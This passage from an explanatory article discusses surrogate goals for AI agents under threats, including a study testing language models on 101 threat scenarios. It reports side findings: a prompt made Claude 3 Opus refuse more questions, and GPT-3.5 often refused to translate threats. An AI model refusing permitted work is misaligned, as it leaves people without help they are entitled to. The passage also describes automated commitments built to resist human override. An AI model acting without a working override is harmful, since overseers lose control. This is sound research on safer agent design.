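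Suppose Bob lets an AI agent decide whether to pay Alice, and he makes the agent care as much about Alice burning $500 of her own money as about her pressing the button. Pressing the button would also cost her $500, so she can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent would give in to either threat 60 per cent of the time, she gains $400 on average either way. But Bob's average loss falls from $4,600 to $600 if she threatens to burn the money, because he loses nothing when his agent refuses and she burns it.

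Unlike a refusal policy, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong her bargaining position is. The surrogate goal protects him from harm when a threat fails, but it doesn't protect him from extortion, because he still pays her as often as before.

A surrogate goal must also be credible. Bob would like his agent to refuse whenever Alice threatens only to burn her own money, since he would lose nothing by refusing. But if Alice suspects that the agent is even slightly more likely to refuse this threat than a threat to press the button, she does better to threaten to press the button. Bob therefore needs a way to bind his agent to the surrogate goal and prove to Alice that it is bound. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in their 2025 paper that this proof seems to require a high degree of transparency into how the delegate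 makes decisions. Such transparency may be possible for some AI agents, but it seems unattainable when people make the decisions themselves.

Even if Alice believes him, she has no reason to choose the harmless threat over the real one when both work equally well. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the real threat. But a threatener who doesn't notice the surrogate goal may make the real threat anyway and meet more resistance.

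### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat that cost the threatener the same amount. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

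They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to real ones.
3. A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding real threat, and respond to the translation.
4. A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

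The three-step procedure used a separate conversation for each step, so the model that decided whether to give in was given only the translated threat. A model told that refusing would cause no real harm might be less willing to give in. The procedure takes the decision away from anyone who would be tempted to back out, as Schelling's buyer does by sending an agent with limited authority.

The researchers sampled twenty responses to each threat to estimate how often a model gave in. Fine-tuning made responses to surrogate and real threats most similar. The three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step results are limited, however, because GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, leaving usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

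The researchers also tested for side effects, since an agent that cares about burning money might try to prevent it even when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models could reason step by step and by more than 10 when they could not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on scores.

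These results support the three-step procedure, but the models are more than two years old, and newer ones might follow the simple prompt better. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts because some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats about as often as real ones. The final scenarios offered only two choices, giving in or refusing. A real target might also take countermeasures, and it isn't always clear what the equivalent countermeasure to a surrogate threat would be. The experiment also didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

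### Commitment devices with two uses

Surrogate goals and token games need reliable commitments, but such commitments can also help extortionists. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it supports both cooperation and threats. Ransomware, for example, would be more effective if criminals could bind themselves to restore a victim's files after payment. AI-controlled weapons could make threats with complicated conditions credible, and so make coercion more common.

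An automated commitment may also be hard to stop if it turns out to be a mistake. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. An override would make such mistakes less likely, but some threats are credible only if nobody can intervene, so a threatener has a reason to leave one out.

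*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends limiting where AI agents can make binding commitments and what kinds they can make. It also suggests giving agents unique identifiers so that they can build reputations. An extortionist could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but would have to accept any losses from doing so and avoid being punished.
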